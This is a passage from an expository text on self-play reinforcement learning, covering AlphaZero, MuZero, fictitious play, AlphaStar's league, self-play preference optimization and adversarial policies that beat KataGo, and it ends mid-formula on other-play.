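At the end of the game, the rules give the result $z$, and each position goes into the training data with its own visit shares and the result for the player who was about to move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the loss as follows, with $k$ here standing for their regularization constant:

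$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the predicted result towards the actual one, the second moves the priors towards the visit shares, and the third discourages large weights. The updated network then guides the searches in the next games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview, describes this as a form of generalized policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

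### A position with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the network strongly prefers A. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each move returns the same value every time the search tries it, and ignore the added noise. An untried move starts with an average of zero. After 800 simulations, the formula gives roughly these numbers:

| Move | Network's prior | Value found by search | Visits | New target for the prior |
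|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 130 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 654 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 16 | 0.02 |

The first four simulations all go to A because of its high prior. By then A's score has fallen to about 0.75 and B's has risen to the same level, so the search tries B. It finds a better value there and keeps returning. After 800 simulations, the three scores are within 0.003 of one another because A and C have low values but few visits relative to their priors, while B has a high value but many visits.

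The program will probably play B, and training will raise B's prior whatever happens next. If the priors matched the targets exactly, the second term of the loss would fall from about 1.11 to 0.54, its minimum for these targets. The game's result affects only the first term, which would be 0.81 after a win and 1.21 after a loss if the network had predicted $v = 0.10$.

This is a large improvement on the noughts and crosses network's method, which penalizes a good move if a later blunder loses the game. With search, a game of 200 moves provides 200 training examples of which move to choose, and the loser's positions are as useful as the winner's.

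The network can also learn mistakes from the search, however. If the search missed a refutation of B, training has made a bad move more likely. But the next search from that position will spend more time on replies to B, so it is more likely to find the refutation, and losses will lower the network's estimates for the positions B leads to. If the search always returned the priors unchanged, the network would learn nothing new about choosing moves.

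A search with a few hundred simulations is not guaranteed to improve on an imperfect network. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether it does by running a single network with different amounts of search throughout its training. In Go, longer searches made the network play much better, and the advantage lasted to the end of training. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, the gain was smaller but still clear. They also trained a similar network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without search. It learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. This result supports using search to train the network, although they made this comparison on only one game.

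### Beating the version that learned from people

Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program played about 4.9 million games against itself over three days of training, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, a later version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

DeepMind changed several other things when it dropped human games, so the 100–0 score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dropping them. AlphaGo Zero combined the older AlphaGo's separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions into one. It also took only the stones on the board as input, without the hand-designed features of earlier versions, and no longer used fast random games to evaluate positions.

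DeepMind made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. Klein (2022) reports in *Neural Networks for Chess* that the human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it during training and finished stronger. The human-trained network was still always better at predicting experts' moves. By learning to imitate experts, it had also learned their mistakes, and slotting had been a similar mistake among backgammon experts.

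The computer scientist Satinder Singh, in a commentary quoted by Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), took the result to suggest that reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. The evidence supports him for Go. But the human-trained network never went on to play itself, so the comparison with it doesn't show that human games are a bad starting point for self-play. Master did start from human games and ended up weaker, but it also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways.

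In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far generated all the self-play games. After each round of training, the new network played against that one and replaced it only if it won at least 55% of the games. The margin made it less likely that a lucky but weaker network would start producing the training data. Samuel had a similar reason for letting Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games.

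### AlphaZero drops the test and adds two games

AlphaZero, announced two months later, applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which a player can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game from random weights, with the same settings for all three except the amount of exploration noise.

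AlphaZero removed the 55% test, so the latest network always generated the games, even if it was temporarily worse than an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues identify this as the only difference in the self-play procedure. AlphaZero also predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. It no longer used rotations and reflections, which turn each Go position into eight equivalent training examples, because pawns in chess move in only one direction.

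The fully trained programs played 100 games against a strong opponent in each game, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, winner of a 2016 computer championship | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

The Go result shows that a program can reach this level without the 55% test, but not how much the test contributed, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

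AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute its success partly to the network, which directed the search to promising moves. They also suggest that Monte Carlo tree search is less affected by errors in the network's evaluations because it averages many of them, so the errors tend to cancel. Stockfish's search takes the best or worst value at each step, which can carry a single large error back to the current position.

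The 2017 chess match attracted criticism. The Chessprogramming wiki mentions disputed playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero, but still calls the result a tremendous achievement. DeepMind's later 1,000-game match is better evidence. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a report on Chess.com. It also won matches in which Stockfish had ten times as much thinking time. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored about 57% in the main match, so it was clearly stronger, but by a much smaller margin than its unbeaten result in 2017 might suggest.

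Silver and colleagues describe the training as *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate), but list that they supplied the complete rules, inputs arranged to match the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves (used to scale the noise), and a maximum game length. None of this indicated which moves were good. But besides determining who won, the rules let every search work out where moves would lead.

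### What the method needs

AlphaZero's method most clearly requires a way to work out the consequences of a move and an unambiguous result at the end. A language model writing an essay can't simulate the reader's reaction the way AlphaZero simulates moves, and no rule scores the finished essay. The model therefore lacks both the visit shares and the game result $z$ that AlphaZero learned from.

This kind of training also requires enough computing power to play a very large number of games. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate games. It played 44 million chess games in nine hours, and at 800 simulations per move, a game with 100 moves needs 80,000 simulations. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, reached superhuman strength after two weeks on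 2,000 graphics processors. Better methods have since greatly reduced the computation needed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) estimates that another open-source program, KataGo, learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF, measured by how many times each ran its neural network.

The last requirement is a search that can find better moves than the raw policy in the time available, which a perfect simulator alone does not guarantee.

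### What MuZero could do without

Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero to test whether a program could learn the consequences of moves for itself. One part of its network converts the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a proposed move and produces the next hidden state, and a third predicts the policy and value from a hidden state. The search can then look ahead without using the rules. Hidden states are trained only to lead to accurate predictions of the search's move choices, the value and any rewards along the way, so they don't have to describe the board.

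AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of a game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three, except that it still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree it relies on the model alone, which soon stops predicting moves that never occur in its games.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. MuZero's search, which used a learned model, took about 0.1 seconds per move during training. With up to 10 seconds per move, it still performed as well as AlphaZero's search, which used the real rules.

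The paper describes this as learning without any knowledge of the rules, which is true of the search but not of the whole training process. A program that applied the rules still ran every real game, supplied the legal moves and reported the winner. MuZero shows that a system can learn the rules well enough to plan with them if it can play many games in which another program enforces them.

MuZero also relaxed two of the other conditions. It learned 57 Atari video games, which have one player and give points during play, so the method needs neither an opponent nor a single result at the end. It outscored the previous best system in 42 of them. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze needed fewer new games because it searched old ones again with its latest network, which produced better training targets from the same experience. It learned from 200 million frames per game, compared with 20 billion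 for the original. Its median score was lower, at about seven times the human level instead of about 20 times, but still beat earlier systems trained on the same number of frames.

Search helped less on Atari, where extra simulations stopped improving play after about 100 per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero could still learn an effective policy in Ms. Pac-Man with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

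MuZero needed informative rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to complete a long series of actions before scoring, it scored zero, while a human tester scored about 4,750. The method also doesn't directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker, because a player who doesn't know the other players' cards has no single current position from which to start the search.

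## Choosing opponents so that a win means progress

AlphaZero always trained against its latest network, and in chess, shogi and Go that was enough. In some other games, a program can beat its previous version after every round of training and never get any better. Pollack and Blair's backgammon champions showed a mild form of this when some of them beat one another in a circle. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case and is small enough to work through by hand.

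### Going round in circles

Suppose policies are trained one after another to play rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Each new policy is the *best response* to the previous one, meaning the policy that scores highest against it. If the first policy always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each new policy wins every game against its predecessor, but the fourth is identical to the first.

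*Fictitious play* is an older method that changes the opponent. Each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier policies, as if the opponent picked one of them at random before each game. After three rounds, the earlier policies are one rock and two papers. Paper and scissors would then both earn an average of a third of a point per game. In the table, the next policy breaks such ties by switching to a different move.

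| Round | Best response to the latest policy | Fictitious play | Fictitious play's record (rock/paper/scissors) | Most an opponent could earn per game against that record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 1/0/0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | paper | paper | 1/1/0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 1/2/0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | rock | scissors | 1/2/1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | 1/2/2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | 1/2/3 | 0.17 |
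| 7 | rock | rock | 2/2/3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | paper | rock | 3/2/3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | scissors | rock | 4/2/3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | rock | paper | 4/3/3 | 0.10 |

The average of the second column also approaches a third of each move, but only because the game is so symmetrical. If a win with rock counts double, best responses to the latest policy still follow the same cycle, and always playing rock earns a third of a point per game against their average. Fictitious play would instead approach the right mixture for that game, which is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors.

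### Which policy the guarantee covers

That mixture is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the equilibrium in symmetric games of this kind as a policy or mixture that beats or ties all others. It loosely replaces the idea of a best player in games that don't have one. But it is a cautious choice that only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every time.

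*Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from this. If $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average score of $\pi'$ against $\pi$ in a symmetric zero-sum game, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi)$$

Exploitability is 0 at equilibrium and 1 for a policy that always plays rock. The last column of the table gives the exploitability of fictitious play's average policy.

In two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play's mixture of past policies converges to a Nash equilibrium, but the latest policy may not. In the table, the latest policy is always a single move with an exploitability of 1, and it still would be after ten thousand rounds. To use the mixture, a program has to keep its old networks and pick one at random at the start of each game. The guarantee also assumes exact best responses, which a neural network can only approximate. Training against only the latest policy has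 no such guarantee, even for two players.

The latest policy can converge if each update stops short of the best response. Suppose the next policy plays each move with probability proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is that move's average score against the latest policy. Starting from always rock, the next policy plays 24% rock, 67% paper and 9% scissors. Over the first four updates, the exploitability of the latest policy falls from 1 to 0.42, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09, without any averaging. Using $e^{2u}$ favors high-scoring moves more strongly, and the policies keep circling unless each update moves only part of the way toward the new probabilities. The larger the multiplier on $u$, the smaller the updates have to be.

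Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used this relationship to train Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways. A penalty kept the program's moves close to random ones. The researchers began with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduced both. Reducing the penalty too cautiously left the program's play underdeveloped, while reducing it too fast brought quick gains but produced a policy that lost its variety and was often easy to exploit.

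Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, so these games test exploitability better than a single match would. But one person's best attempt only sets a lower limit on what a perfect opponent could win. Ataraxos also searched ahead during the games, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of damped self-play.

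The training cost less than $8,000. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, used about 30 times as many self-play games. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website, but Sokota and colleagues object that most strong players had left the site by then. DeepNash also lost to Niemeijer in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship.

Ordinary self-play can work with hidden information too. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a real-time strategy game using only wins and losses as the reward. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. Averaging weights produces a single new network, whereas averaging in fictitious play means choosing among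 old ones, so fictitious play's convergence guarantee doesn't carry over.

### More players and shared interests

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee doesn't hold with three players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and everyone breaks even on average. But if two of them agree to always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, loses an average of one point per game.

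Self-play scores can also mislead when players have shared interests, because a high score shows only that the copies agree with one another. For example, two drivers on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Self-play can settle on either equilibrium, and a policy that never crashes into its copies may crash into a driver who learned the other convention.

A similar problem appears in driving simulators. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes planners trained by self-play for $10^{11}$ steps, then tested among copies of themselves and among cars that followed a standard traffic model. Longer training did not close the gap between the two tests. The paper recommends the approach of an earlier system, GigaFlow, which varied the rewards during training so that the copies drove in different ways. Varied rewards don't remove the problem entirely. *What Emerges and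 What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that policies built on GigaFlow's ideas for use in Tartu, Estonia, drove in varied styles but still relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

Self-play can still be useful in such games, despite the weaker guarantees. Ataraxos's methods also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In two-player games, the program averaged 24.65 points out of 25. But its partner ran the same trained policy, so the score doesn't measure how well it would play with anyone else.

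### Separating skill from style

Most games are neither as circular as rock-paper-scissors nor as orderly as a race, in which the faster runner beats everyone slower. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game can be split into these two components. Let $\phi(v, w)$ be the score of policy $v$ against policy $w$, so that $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. A game is *transitive* if each policy has a rating $f$ that fully explains its results:

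$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

A game is *cyclic* if each policy's wins and losses cancel out over the whole population. Each policy's rating is its average score against the population. In a mixed game, the differences in rating form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits games this way and proves that the split is unique for a given population.

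Suppose A beats B in 85% of games, B beats C in 85%, and C beats A in 55%, with no draws. If a player's rating is its win rate minus its loss rate, averaged over all three players with a score of zero against its own copy, then A has a rating of 0.2, B has 0 and C has −0.2.

| Match | Average score | Difference in rating | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B against C | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
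| C against A | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

If A is the latest policy, C counts as an improvement because it wins 55% of its games against A, even though C is the weakest of the three overall. Self-play relies on the assumption that a policy that beats the latest one also beats the earlier ones, and the cyclic part makes that assumption fail.

Ratings also depend on which policies are in the population. If C counts twice, A's rating falls to 0.125 and B's rises to 0.175, so B looks best although no result has changed. Adding a copy of a policy doesn't change the effective Nash mixture, however, so Balduzzi and colleagues trained each new policy against a Nash mixture of the current population. In a variation, each policy in the mixture trained only against opponents that it already beat or tied, to build on its strengths. They tested both methods on two highly cyclic games in which players divide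 limited resources between contests. The variation produced the strongest populations, and both methods did much better than self-play.

Results against a population of opponents can still be misleading if the population is missing a strategy. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was better overall, because the cycle becomes visible only when scissors is added.

### The spinning top

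*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places real games on a spectrum from fully transitive to fully cyclic. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more specific picture, in which height represents skill and the width at each height represents the number of policies that beat one another in cycles. The shape resembles a spinning top. It is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody, and wide in the middle because many mediocre styles counter one another.

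They proved that the middle can be very wide, since Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies, each beating the next. In the proof, each player uses its early moves to signal an identification number, and the two players then deliberately produce the result that a table assigns to that pair of numbers. No sensible player would do this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that training will run into them.

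The top also suggests how many opponents a learner needs. Suppose policies fall into layers, where every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one and cycles occur only within layers. If the population contains a whole layer, a newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher layer. If it contains only part of the layer, the newcomer might just be the next policy in a cycle. To guarantee progress, the population must be at least as large as the lowest layer that any member occupies, provided at least one member is already above the widest layer. If all members start below the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as that layer. In a purely transitive game, each layer has one policy, so one opponent is enough.

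Czarnecki and colleagues tested how population size affects training, using tables of results between about 1,000 sampled players per game. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through players without lasting improvement. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best players in almost all experiments. In a purely cyclic game, no population size was enough.

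This analysis can't be used to choose how many opponents to train against, because finding the width of the widest layer requires going through the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. The analysis is more useful for explaining why a good starting point helps. Human examples or a powerful search can place a learner above the widest part, where fewer opponents are enough. This may be why AlphaZero succeeded by playing only against its latest version. But Czarnecki and colleagues relied partly on each famous program's training method to infer how much of the spinning top it had to explore, so those programs don't independently confirm the theory.

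### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. Each player controls one of three races, and many strategies can be beaten by a specific counter-strategy. DeepMind (2019) announced that its program AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain how they trained it in a *league* of current agents and frozen earlier copies. Twelve agents trained at once for 44 days, and the league eventually held almost 900 players:

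| Agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% past players of every kind, 15% past players they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | to become the final players |
| Main exploiters | 3 | the main agents, including easier past versions when the exploiter is losing badly | to find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiters | 6 | all past players | to find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

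Choosing past players at random would have wasted many games on opponents that the agent nearly always beat. The league therefore chose each past opponent with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's chance of winning and a larger $p$ favours hard opponents more strongly. With $p = 2$, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games.

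Exploiters don't need to be good all-round players. A main exploiter trained until it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or ran out of time. It then left a frozen copy of itself in the league and started again from a network that imitated human players. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* describes a match in which AlphaStar plugged a gap in a defensive wall of buildings with a single unit. Vinyals credited this habit to reinforcement learning in general, but especially to the exploiters.

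The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These ablations used one map, one race and shorter training. They compared four ways for the main agents to choose opponents, without exploiters. Elo is a rating scale on which a larger gap means the higher-rated player is more likely to win.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training |
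|---|---|---|
| Latest selves only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past selves equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past selves, favouring hard ones | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half latest selves, half hard past selves | 1540 | about 70% |

Training only against the latest selves produced almost as high a rating as the best mixture of latest and past selves, but agents trained that way typically lost to at least one of their earlier versions. Training only against past selves prevented most of this forgetting but made the agents much weaker. Using half of each kept the rating high and prevented most of the forgetting. Adding main exploiters then raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. So dedicated opponents helped considerably more than past selves did, at least as measured by Elo.

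AlphaStar's full league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Results among the main agents had become nearly transitive, with recent versions consistently beating older ones, which was the purpose of the league. However, AlphaStar's online games were anonymous, so they didn't test whether a person could find a weakness and use it repeatedly.

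Much of AlphaStar's strength also came from human data. It first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games, and later training penalized it for moving away from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following human strategies. In the ablations, imitation alone reached an Elo of 936, while reinforcement learning without human data reached only 149. The league was very good at improving strategies that people had already found, but these results give little reason to think it would have discovered them without that data.

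### OpenAI Five's smaller dose of the past

OpenAI used a simpler mixture for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Its program, OpenAI Five, played against its latest version in 80% of training games and past versions in the other 20% (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI included past versions to avoid *strategy collapse*, in which an agent forgets how to play against other opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

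Each past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and training chose it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. If the current agent lost, the score stayed the same. If it won, the past version's score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions. Dividing by $p_i$ makes each fall larger for versions that rarely get chosen, which compensates for their playing fewer games. Versions that the agent has outgrown gradually drop out of training, and those that still beat it stay.

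OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in 2019, then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. That percentage includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. The program learned without recorded human games, but people designed extra rewards for events such as collecting resources. It also played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

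Berner and colleagues don't report a comparison without the past versions, so we can't tell from these results whether the 20% share was necessary or a different share would have worked better. AlphaStar's ablations are much better evidence for including past opponents.

### When answers compete

Language models can play a similar game in which each move is a whole answer. A *preference model* reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that people would prefer the first. The language model then learns to write answers that win these comparisons against other answers of its own.

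The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO gives each answer a single reward, just as Elo gives each player a single rating, so neither can represent a cycle. But a group's preferences can be cyclic even if each person's are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same reward, which predicts a 50% chance for every pair when the real figure is 67%.

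*Nash learning from human feedback* keeps the pairwise preferences and looks for an equilibrium instead of the highest reward. The equilibrium is a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the example, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. In practice, a KL penalty makes the equilibrium a compromise between winning comparisons and staying close to the reference model.

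*Self-play preference optimization* approaches an equilibrium in small steps. The current model writes several answers to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the current model's answers. Training then aims for

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the estimated win rate of answer $y$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 1$, an answer that wins 80% of the time gains a factor of about 1.8 relative to one that wins 20%. If the model already gives A, B and C equally often, each wins exactly half the time and nothing changes. If it gives A too often, C wins more than half the time and becomes more likely. As with fictitious play, the basic convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies over all rounds, whereas a developer would normally release only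 the last one.

Both methods are self-play because the language model competes with its own answers, but both still need an external signal. A separate preference model, usually trained on human comparisons, determines which answer wins, as the rules do in checkers. It is much less reliable than the rules of a game. If it wrongly favours long answers, training will produce a policy that no other policy can beat under that preference, but whose answers are too long.

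## Testing a self-taught player against strangers and human partners

When a program is rated against copies of itself, the rating is an average over the games those copies play. Suppose a Go program badly misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one self-play game in 10,000. Even if it lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. An opponent that could steer every game into such a position would win nearly every time. Copies rarely do this, because they misjudge the same positions and training doesn't push either side toward them.

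Unfamiliar opponents can expose a weakness like this, but only if they happen to find it. Niemeijer spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which tested it harder than ordinary games would have. Researchers can also automate the search by training an opponent solely to beat one particular player. A player that nobody can exploit may still be a terrible partner, so cooperative games need a different kind of test.

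### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Go enthusiasts and professionals had used the open-source program KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then found a weakness in it that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The adversary was a neural network with a tree search, much like KataGo, but it played its training games against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero's search uses one network to choose moves for both sides. This requires the ability to run a copy of KataGo, but not access to its network's weights.

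The adversary started from random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against a full-strength opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. Later they also increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

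A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found something more serious. It lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically gives itself a more than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture. The adversary's results depend on how many simulations, or *visits*, KataGo uses to choose each move:

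| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

KataGo played these games without the passing rule. With the rule, the adversary still won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, a search level that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Extra search helps but isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

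As with Niemeijer's games against Ataraxos, these results only set a lower limit on exploitability. A 97.3% win rate means exploitability is at least about 0.95, on the scale where always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. We could conclude much less from a failed attack, since a longer one might succeed. The attack on KataGo used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This doesn't fit the spinning-top picture well, because amateurs and KataGo would have to share a layer. Self-play may still have moved KataGo past the strategies that come up in normal games, but KataGo's strength didn't guarantee that it had moved past other strategies.

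People could reproduce the adversary's wins. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against KataGo and four more programs. Two of those were Leela Zero, against which the adversary had won only 6.1% of games, and ELF OpenGo, against which it had won 3.5%, so people adapted the strategy to new opponents much better than the network that discovered it.

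### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a newer network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, after more than twice as much of this training. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information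 from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. They trained this program from scratch by self-play and estimated that, with enough search, it reached the level of top human players.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Strategy of the new adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
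|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | the same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
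| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row shows an entirely new weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The adversary found it using only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table never won more than 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won nearly every game against the undefended KataGo with that much search. After each round of training, KataGo also won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just faced. But a small change to the size or contents of the ring brought the weakness back, even though a human player would find all the versions about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings instead of learning the general idea.

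The transformer result rules out one popular explanation, that convolutional networks fail on large rings because they process the board locally. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since playing an opponent that plays the same way may discourage exploration. They can't separate this from a general weakness of deep learning, because they didn't train a strong Go program by any other method. They suggest trying a population of opponents. AlphaStar's main exploiters found weaknesses much as these adversaries did, but during training, when the discoveries could still improve the final player. Doing this in Go would take a lot of computation, since finding attacks in the nine-round defence took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

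### Copies that agree on a private code

Copies of a player in a cooperative game can settle on a convention that strangers don't share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

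Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each when both players choose the same one. Self-play settles on one of these, such as the third from the left, and earns 1 point per game. A second training run may settle on the seventh, and then players from the two runs earn nothing together. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They do much better if both choose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out, but ordinary self-play doesn't favor it because it is worth less.

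*Other-play* changes the training so that a policy can't rely on arbitrary choices. It looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)\right]$$

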